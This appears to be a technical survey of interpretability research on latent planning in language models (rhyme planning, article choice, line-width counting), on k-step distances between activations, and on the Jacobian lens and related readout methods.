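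Researchers asked a language model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line, by combining the need for a rhyme with the subject of the poem. Features for the sound of "it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features, which later raised the probability of the final word.

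The team then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn and measured the probability of a different final word. Only the change at the line break affected that probability. The words between the line break and the final word were fixed, so the effect can't have come from the model writing a different line. The experiment comes close to the strict test for couplets, which also requires the next-token probabilities at the line break to stay the same.

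The planned word also shaped the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features supported features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, the team added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The added word often didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The first word of the line also changed, so comparing next-token distributions at the line break might have detected the new plan. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of what the model was doing on its own, because adding a feature only shows what that feature can make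 the model do.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes.

### What counts as latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this kind of evidence into a definition. A model that has read $n$ tokens engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a word or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

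- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output $t$ at some position $n+k$, with $k>1$.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to output a context that leads up to $t$.

They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". At "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the forward condition. But the model can write "is" without knowing which city comes next, so the representation probably doesn't meet the backward condition.

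The objection to next-token distances requires only forward planning. If the model did use such a representation of Austin, it would be an especially clear example, because the representation would affect a later token without affecting the next one. Backward planning is a stronger claim about what the model does, but it makes the plan easier to detect from the model's predictions, since the plan changes those predictions for the words leading up to the planned one.

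Both conditions require an intervention, and Hanna and Ameisen's experiment on short children's stories shows why a probe isn't enough. They gave several Qwen-3 models and Llama-3-8B the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. A small probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals the model would choose. In Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first.

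They then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, fewer than 10% of the outputs switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original. So the animal in the output mostly didn't depend on what the probe had read at that position. Earlier tokens could still have determined it, or the models could have computed it only when they reached the word.

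### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest evidence of planning comes from a simpler task, choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" if it is going to output "accountant" next, but "a" if it is going to output "bookkeeper". They tested Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which needed "an".

All the models were usually right when the correct article was "a". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". Performance on "an" improved at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. The smaller models' difficulty went beyond finding the noun. In a related task, where the model had to count how many animals remained, small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", which had the right number but didn't use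 it to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planned noun caused the choice of article. They used transcoders to find features for the noun that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely when the model had succeeded. Multiplying them by five made the correct article much more likely when the model had failed, even in the 4B and 8B models. Both effects appeared almost only when the correct answer was "an". Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

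A feature for "accountant" raises the logit of "an" largely through other features that promote "a" or "an", rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When the researchers froze all other features, so that only direct effects remained, most of the effect disappeared. The ability didn't carry over to Spanish articles. The models had few features for the planned noun in Spanish, and no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right.

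These results are good evidence of latent planning but weaker evidence for the objection, because the plan changes the next-token prediction. A next-token distance would separate a state encoding a plan to write "accountant" from one encoding a plan to write "bookkeeper", because the words take different articles. It might not separate "accountant" from "architect", which both take "an", but the experiment doesn't compare such pairs. The planned word is also only two tokens away.

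### Do open models plan a whole line of verse?

To test longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted. When they traced how the larger models produced rhymes, they found little planning at the start of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of the line become active shortly before it. These features cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound of its last word.

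Amplifying the end-detecting features early in the second line made every model except the smallest rhyme more than two words sooner than usual. On couplets that the larger models had always rhymed, suppressing these features cut their rhyming rate to below 20%.

The researchers also suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition.

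To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the model's original second line and the one it wrote under steering, and removed the last word of each. They then had the steered model complete both. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there, but it did about equally well with either line. Steering did change the words inside the line, in the 8B and 14B models by more than ordinary random sampling would. Because the new wording did not lead up to the new rhyme any better, they conclude that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

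They did find that the models sometimes prepared for a word a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, for example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". But when they amplified such features in fragments of children's stories, the 14B model used the corresponding word, remained coherent and adapted the preceding words to it in only about 10% of its outputs.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words, such as *king* and *ring* or *light* and *night*. To steer from rhyme group 1 to rhyme group 2, they computed

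$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_2 - \bar h_1),$$

where $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_2$ are the average activations over 85 lines from each group, at one layer and one position. They added $s$ at that position only and sampled 50 completions for each test line. At the last word of the first line, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, except in two of the weakest models. For instance, a line ending in "wing" led Gemma2 9B to write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards the sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

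Maar and colleagues test for backward planning by giving the model only the second line, without its last word, and having it fill in the gap. Without the first line, the prompt no longer sets a rhyme, but if the second line was written to suit one, the model should produce that rhyme more often than chance. All 23 models did so. When the line had been written under steering, they produced the new rhyme at similar rates. Maar and colleagues therefore describe implicit planning as universal in these models, starting at 1 billion parameters.

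The two tests differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model completed the line, which may have pushed it towards the new rhyme so strongly that the wording made little difference. Maar and colleagues' test isolates the wording, so it can detect weaker preparation. But a result above chance doesn't show that the model planned from the start of the line, since the last few words may be enough to produce it. For example, "in the" makes "night" more likely than "rain". Words that rhyme may also share a subject, as "light" and "night" do, and a line about that subject would favour them even if sound had no effect on the model's choice of words.

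Both sets of results fit a model that prepares its rhyme mostly near the end of the line. Maar and colleagues' study of Gemma2 9B supports this. They identified two attention heads that read from the end of the first line throughout the second, so the rhyme is available all along, but these heads usually make a significant difference to predictions only towards the end. In one couplet, steering made "sun and rain" a more likely ending than "every trick". Changing only the outputs of these two heads reproduced 89% of that shift, and the figure ranged from 59% to 93% across the four couplets tested.

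The same team also steered answers to questions such as which large mammal is endangered. Adding a vector at the end of the question could change the answer from an elephant to a whale, and the article from "an" to "a". Steering affected the article in all 23 models. This design addresses the objection better than the other a/an task because the prompt always continues with a line break and the word "Answer:", so the steered activation has to affect the answer across this fixed text. A good next-token prediction at the question mark would be a line break for either animal.

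### Where models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui compared probes with patches on 14 models and found that, in most of them, the activation that determines the rhyme is at the last word of the first line. The probes predicted the coming rhyme word more accurately at the line break than at later positions, even though those are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, probe accuracy was higher at the line break than at the first token of the second line by 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, this difference was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest.

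The models therefore don't appear to pass a readable copy of the rhyme from each token to the next. Later positions can use attention to retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line.

Patching gave different results for the line break. Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at one position, and the table shows how often the model then switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
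|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. When Ma and Rui patched it one layer at a time, patches at the last word worked in early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the line break began to work at about the same depth, as the model moved information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

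Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information to the line break. In one experiment, information about the new rhyme could reach the line break only through these heads, and the new rhyme still appeared in 57% of samples. Replacing the entire activation at the best layer produced it in 63%. Sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Both prompts in each pair also shared the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a different first word can't explain the change of rhyme. The activation at the line break must have affected later tokens through attention. The evidence is limited to five pairs of prompts, and the test doesn't require the next-token probabilities at the line break to match.

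Maar and colleagues agree that the line break is important in Gemma3 27B, and they found a similarly strong effect in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. When they blocked attention to only the last word or only the line break in Gemma3 27B, the model could still complete the rhyme, so each position can partly substitute for the other.

Whether the other models plan depends partly on what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count a successful intervention at the last word as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui say that these models simply condition on the last word. Their description seems more accurate, because an activation at "fright" would encode the sound of "fright" even if the model represented no particular rhyme.

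Under either description, next-token distances can miss differences between activations that affect later tokens. "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear" are both followed by a comma and a line break, so a full-run next-token distance between the activations at the last word should be small. Yet swapping those activations changes a rhyme about eight tokens later in models of all three families.

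### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input doesn't give the length of each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

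In one example with a line width of 50 characters, the current line has reached 42 characters and ends with "called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space and the full stop. Only eight are left, so the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

A linear regression on the activations after an early layer recovers the character count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve rather than along a single direction, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation along the curve. Ten features each cover a stretch of it. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

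A curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in few dimensions, and it allows attention heads to compare the count with the width of the line of text. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a straight line, the model would need either very long vectors or very small steps between neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

### Comparing the count with the width

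The model represents the line width at the line-break tokens, where it records how long the preceding line was. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. A simplified version with a circle shows how they can do so. Let the model represent a count $i$ by the point $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and a width $w$ by $(\cos\omega w, \sin\omega w)$, where $\omega$ sets the spacing of the points. If the query matrix rotates the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, the match between query and key is

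$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big(\omega\,(w - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The match is strongest when $w = i + \varepsilon$, that is, when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters are left, whatever the width. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines, the match would be proportional to $i \cdot w$, so it would keep growing with both numbers and have no peak at the edge of the line of text. A circle gives only a broad peak, and the extra dimensions in the real model allow a sharper one.

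The model combines several boundary heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter near the end of the line. A single head can't do this; the output of one, for example, is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain.

Later layers compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the likely next word. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a flat boundary in three dimensions predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model has to represent the likely next word before it outputs either that word or a line break, so "aluminum" is active inside the model even though the output is a line break.

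### Why the count rarely affects the next token

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it from an early layer. The loss rose sharply when the correct next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the count with a different one,

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$. Restricting this change to the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

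In the middle of a line, two activations can carry different character counts and still give nearly the same next-token prediction. Suppose two lines are each limited to 80 characters, and one has reached 20 while the other has reached 30. Any ordinary word fits on both. If the same 45 characters follow, the lines reach 65 and 75. An eight-character word now fits only on the first, so the correct predictions differ.

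The model can estimate the number of characters since the last line break at each position, without remembering an earlier count. Heads in the first layer find the line break, estimate how many tokens have followed it, multiply by an average token length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. These heads can read only token embeddings, so their estimate can't depend on counts from earlier positions. Five of them are enough to predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

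The model may therefore compute the count in the middle of a line because it uses the same circuit there as near the edge, where the count is needed, rather than to store the count for later. More generally, decoding the same property at every token of a passage doesn't show whether the model keeps it in memory or recomputes it each time. To find out, a researcher would have to change the property at an early position and check whether it also changes at later ones.

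The line width is a better example of stored information. At a line break, the next token is the first word of the new line, which the length of the previous line normally does little to predict. But many tokens later, when the new line is nearly full, boundary heads read the width from the line break's position. The model could therefore make almost the same next-token prediction at line breaks after lines of 50 and 80 characters, yet break the next line in different places.

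An experiment with misleading text supports the idea that these links between line breaks matter. In files that record code changes, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of any line, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. A more direct test would change the stored width at the earlier line breaks without changing the text, then check whether the prediction changes only near the end of the line.

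## How can a distance count effects on later tokens?

A distance can count later effects by comparing what the model writes over the next $k$ tokens. Suppose a researcher patches an activation $h$ into a prompt and lets the model continue, and let $p_h(w_1,\dots,w_k)$ be the probability that it writes the tokens $w_1$ to $w_k$. The $k$-step distance from $h$ to another activation $h'$, patched into the same place, is the KL divergence

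$$D_k(h,h') = \sum_{w_1,\dots,w_k} p_h(w_1,\dots,w_k)\,\log\frac{p_h(w_1,\dots,w_k)}{p_{h'}(w_1,\dots,w_k)} .$$

The probability of a sequence is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The chain rule for KL divergence follows from this:

$$D_k(h,h') = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}\sim p_h}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_h(\cdot\mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}) \,\|\, p_{h'}(\cdot\mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\big)\Big].$$

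The term for $j=1$ is the full-run next-token distance. The other terms are the expected divergences at later steps, when both runs have received the same tokens in between. No term can be negative, so $D_k$ is at least the next-token distance and never falls as $k$ grows. The next-token distance leaves out $D_k - D_1$, which is zero for final-layer activations because they affect later text only through the next token.

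The Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, shows how much the later terms can add. After "01" and with no text at all, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities of the next two tokens differ:

| Next two tokens | After "01" | With no text |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 0 | 1/6 |

From the state after "01" to the state with no text, the one-step distance is 0. The two-step distance is

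$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/6} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/3} \approx 1.08 \text{ bits}.$$

The distance reaches $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits, with three tokens and then stops growing. After "01", an observer knows the hidden state, which had a probability of 1/3 without any text, and later tokens can't reveal more than that.

The two-step distance is infinite in the opposite direction, because "01" and "11" can't follow "01". In a real model, the softmax keeps the distance finite, but a few nearly impossible continuations can dominate the distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and it never exceeds one bit.

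To count effects on later tokens, a distance has to compare distributions over whole sequences of tokens. In Random-Random-XOR, each later token taken alone has the same distribution at the start of a triple as after a first bit of 0. But the distance over the next two tokens, from the state after the 0 to the start state, is one bit.

### Estimating the distance for one activation

GPT-2 has about $10^{47}$ possible continuations of ten tokens, so researchers have to estimate $D_k$ from samples. They can patch in $h$, sample $k$ tokens from the model, and then feed the same tokens to a run with $h'$ patched in instead. At each position, they compute the KL divergence between the two full next-token distributions. They then sum over positions and average over many sampled continuations to estimate $D_k$.

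The $k$-step distance takes much more computation than a next-token distance. Comparing 1,000 activations with one another takes 1,000 predictions for the next-token distance. With 20 continuations per activation, the $k$-step distance takes 20,000 sampled continuations, and the model has to process each one again with each of the other activations in place, about 20 million times in all. Sampling can also miss rare effects. If two activations lead to different text in only 1% of continuations, 100 samples have a 37% chance of including none of those continuations.

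For a small change to $h$, the calculation needs no second activation. Each term of the chain rule has its own Fisher metric, and the $k$-step version of the pullback metric adds them up:

$$G_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[J_j^\top H_j J_j\big].$$

Here $J_j$ and $H_j$ are defined like $J$ and $H$ in the pullback metric, but for the prediction of the $j$th token. In the toy model with the activation $(a,b)$, a change to $b$ has zero length under the next-token metric. When the sum includes the later position where the prediction depends on $b$, a change of $\delta$ in $b$ at $h=(1,2)$ has a squared length of about $0.07\,\delta^2$.

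Even a perfect estimate of $D_k$ covers only what the patched activation contributes. When Ma and Rui patched the line break in Qwen3-32B, the rhyme almost never changed, because the model could still get it from the last word of the first line. The $k$-step distance at the line break could therefore be close to zero even for two poems with different rhymes. Patching several positions together would include more copies of the information, but would measure the distance between larger parts of the model's state. At the extreme, comparing the model's continuations of two whole texts includes everything, but doesn't show which activation is responsible.

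### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses the same kind of derivatives at much lower cost. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$ they compute one matrix,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right],$$

which averages the effect of a small change at position $t$ on final activations at the same position and all later ones in the prompt. The average runs over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix:

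$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens by how much the activation would, on average, increase the model's tendency to write them now or later.

In one example, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model's output was just the count. As it counted, the lens readout included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the output. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top until the last few layers, where the readout switched to the next token.

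The team also intervened on these concepts. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction associated with one token. To replace a source token's concept with a target's, they put the two directions into a matrix $V$, read off the activation's coordinates $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and exchange them:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

The swap leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both directions unchanged. Replacing "spider" with "ant" while the model worked out how many legs a web-spinning animal has changed its answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps often fail. *J-Space* (2026), an article that explains the method and tries it on an open model, reports a test that used the same concept for different questions, such as a country's capital or language. In that test, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and doubling the strength of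 the swap raised this to 101.

Another intervention also affected later tokens. The team told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model didn't write "lightning" at the start of its reply, but named it later when it reported the thought. Across 100 concepts, this worked in most trials. Because the direction was added in the user's message, its effect had to reach the reply through attention.

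### Comparison with the logit lens

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two on six sets of prompts where the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that is in neither the input nor the next-token prediction. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher on all six sets. Its advantage was modest for multi-step questions and word associations, and substantial for poetry, arithmetic and typing errors. Neither lens gave meaningful readouts in roughly the first third of the network, and the two agreed in the last few layers.

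They also tested the tuned lens, which learns a map at each layer to match the model's final next-token prediction. It matched that prediction better than the other two lenses at every depth, but it recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts in the poetry and association prompts, where the next token at the tested positions was a line break or a full stop. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. Improving a readout's next-token predictions can therefore make it worse at finding information the model will use later.

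### Do later positions matter to the lens?

An appendix to the Anthropic paper describes lenses that use only an activation's effect at its own position, or only its effects at later positions. The team reports that its qualitative results are robust to such choices, including the use of present effects alone. This complicates the comparison above, which seems to favour counting later effects.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, it counted the layer-position pairs at which a known intermediate concept ranked among the lens's top ten tokens.

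| Prompts | All positions | Same position only | Later positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 |
| Multilingual | 40.07 | 33.61 | 30.44 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 18.84 | 16.91 |
| Average of all six sets | 18.71 | 17.07 | 15.02 |

The lens with only same-position effects kept 91% of the average score, and the one with only later effects kept 80%. On multi-step questions, later effects alone did as well as the full lens. Yan and colleagues fitted each lens on only 200 examples and describe the work as still in progress, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

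These results weaken the argument that a readout must include later positions to find content that is missing from the next-token prediction. In the experiment where Claude thought of citrus fruit while copying "crookedly", the next token was "edly". A lens built from present effects could still return "orange", because it averages over a thousand other prompts, and in many of them the same direction would make "orange" more likely as the next word. An ordinary next-token distance uses only the activation's effect in the current text, where "orange" is very unlikely to come next. Averaging over contexts may therefore explain much of the benefit that seemed to come from including later positions.

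However, this works only for content that would affect the next token in some other context. In the toy model, the number $b$ never affects the prediction at its own position, so a lens restricted to that position would miss it in every prompt. The tests are also poorly suited to finding such cases because they look for intermediate concepts with single-word names. A model that represents "orange" probably uses related directions to write the word now and to keep it for later. The width of the previous line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku stores at a line break and uses much later, may have no such link to the next word.

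A direction's present and future effects can differ in a particular text, even when a lens limited to present effects works well. In the "lightning" experiment, the injected direction mattered at a specific moment in the reply. To find out when a direction matters, a researcher has to measure later predictions.

### What averaging removes

A distance defined as the KL divergence between two Jacobian lens readouts wouldn't approximate $D_k$, though it would need only one extra matrix multiplication per activation. The lens combines all later positions into one list of tokens, so it can't represent their order. It also adds up effects with their signs, so opposite effects cancel. If a direction makes "night" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it matters in every context.

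Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. Their version of the lens covers only later positions. For a direction $v$ of length one, they write the strength of the lens's response as

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect of a small change along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect points the same way at successive token positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it points the same way in different contexts. The lens therefore favours steady content, such as the topic of a document, over content whose effect changes from word to word.

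Ostrow and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on a process with several independent hidden states. In one experiment, each state was a position on a ring of eight, and the states moved 0, 2 or 4 places per token. The lens ranked the stationary state highest and the fastest one lowest, as the theory predicts. This held in every trained model at one layer and in all but one at the other. They also propose a family of lenses that weight later positions by a wave of adjustable frequency, which could emphasize faster changes. They acknowledge testing the theory only on toy models.

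A distance can avoid the cancellation by averaging squared effects, as $G_k$ does. *JLD* (2026) similarly averages outer products of gradients over 100 images, for networks that process images, and keeps the 64 directions with the largest average effect on the output. Across 153 small distortions, distances along these directions matched the ranking of changes in the network's output far more closely than distances between the raw activations did. A comparable test on a language model would also have to include later tokens, because a language model, unlike an image encoder, does not produce its output all at once.

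### Other limits of the lens

The Jacobian lens also treats everything after layer $\ell$ as linear. Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a normal distribution, $J_\ell$ would be the best linear predictor of the average present and future final activation. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normal, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a correction for non-normality, and find that the errors from non-normality and from assuming linearity both shrink towards the output. This pattern may explain why readouts are noisy in early layers. *U-Space* (2026) describes the R-Lens, a modified Jacobian lens that changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network and gives cleaner readouts in early layers.

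The lens is also limited because each direction belongs to a single token, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". The Anthropic team partly solved this with the template lens, which averages the activations just before a chosen word in many passages written to lead up to it. Its accuracy stayed roughly constant for words of one to four tokens. But it takes a few hundred runs of the model per word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips from the intermediate concept to the answer.

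Some information that affects later text doesn't appear in the lens. For example, the readout normally omits the character count that Claude uses to break lines. When the team asked Claude to count characters silently, "forty" appeared in the readout at the end of a 40-character line. A $k$-step distance would include the character count with or without that request, provided that $k$ is large enough to reach the next line break.

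Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced parts of the work. In Gemma-3-4B, *J-Space* found "spiders" at the top of the Jacobian lens in layers 22 to 24 for a prompt about the animal that spins webs, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicated some findings on an open model, according to the introduction to the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat the other lenses with as few as ten prompts.

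Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the lens to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of attending to earlier tokens. They fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to the recurrent state. In Mamba-2, the state lens did better on all six sets of prompts. For prompts with typing errors, it scored 0.71 for recovering the intended word, and the residual lens scored 0.30. A distance between residual-stream activations could therefore miss much of what a recurrent model keeps for later.

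Their interventions were less successful. After they changed an intermediate concept in a two-step question, the models often wrote the new concept itself instead of the answer it implies. For example, if a question requires a model to identify Brazil and then name its language, and the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico, the model should answer "Spanish" but might write "Mexico". Making a word more likely in the output is thus easier than changing the reasoning that uses it.

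### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) propose defining the meaning of a text as the distribution over everything that might follow it. To compare two texts, they sample continuations of both and compare the likelihoods the model assigns to each continuation after one text and after the other. The method needs no further training. Its similarity scores agreed well with human judgements and beat those of other methods that use neither training nor special prompts. Comparing likelihoods can also capture relations that run in one direction, such as one sentence implying another, which a symmetric distance can't represent.

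The best argument for this definition is that continuations include questions and their answers. If $q$ is a question about the text and $r$ a reply, then

$$p(r\mid \text{text}, q) = \frac{p(q,r\mid\text{text})}{p(q\mid\text{text})}.$$

If two texts have exactly the same distribution over continuations, the model must therefore answer any question, or series of questions, in the same way after either text.

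A sample of likely continuations may not include any question that would reveal a difference. The Anthropic team gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model kept writing fluent Spanish, but when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Sampling only continuations of the passage would have missed this effect.

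Equal distributions over continuations show only that two texts are equivalent for a particular model. For example, a Connect-4 model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has the same distribution over continuations for any two boards, however different they are.

Conversely, texts with nearly the same meaning can be followed by very different text. "She felt a sudden sense of fright" means almost the same with "fear" in place of "fright", but in a couplet the next line would then need a different rhyme. A translation means the same as the original, but the text after it will usually be in another language. The $k$-step distance counts these differences in wording along with differences in content, and a larger $k$ can make this problem worse.

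A researcher who cares about content could append the same question to both texts, such as whether the woman is afraid, and compare only the answers. The two versions of the line should then give nearly the same answer. But the researcher has to choose the questions, and two texts that give the same answers to one set may give different answers to another. For example, if the question is which words rhyme with the end of the line, "fright" and "fear" are far apart again.
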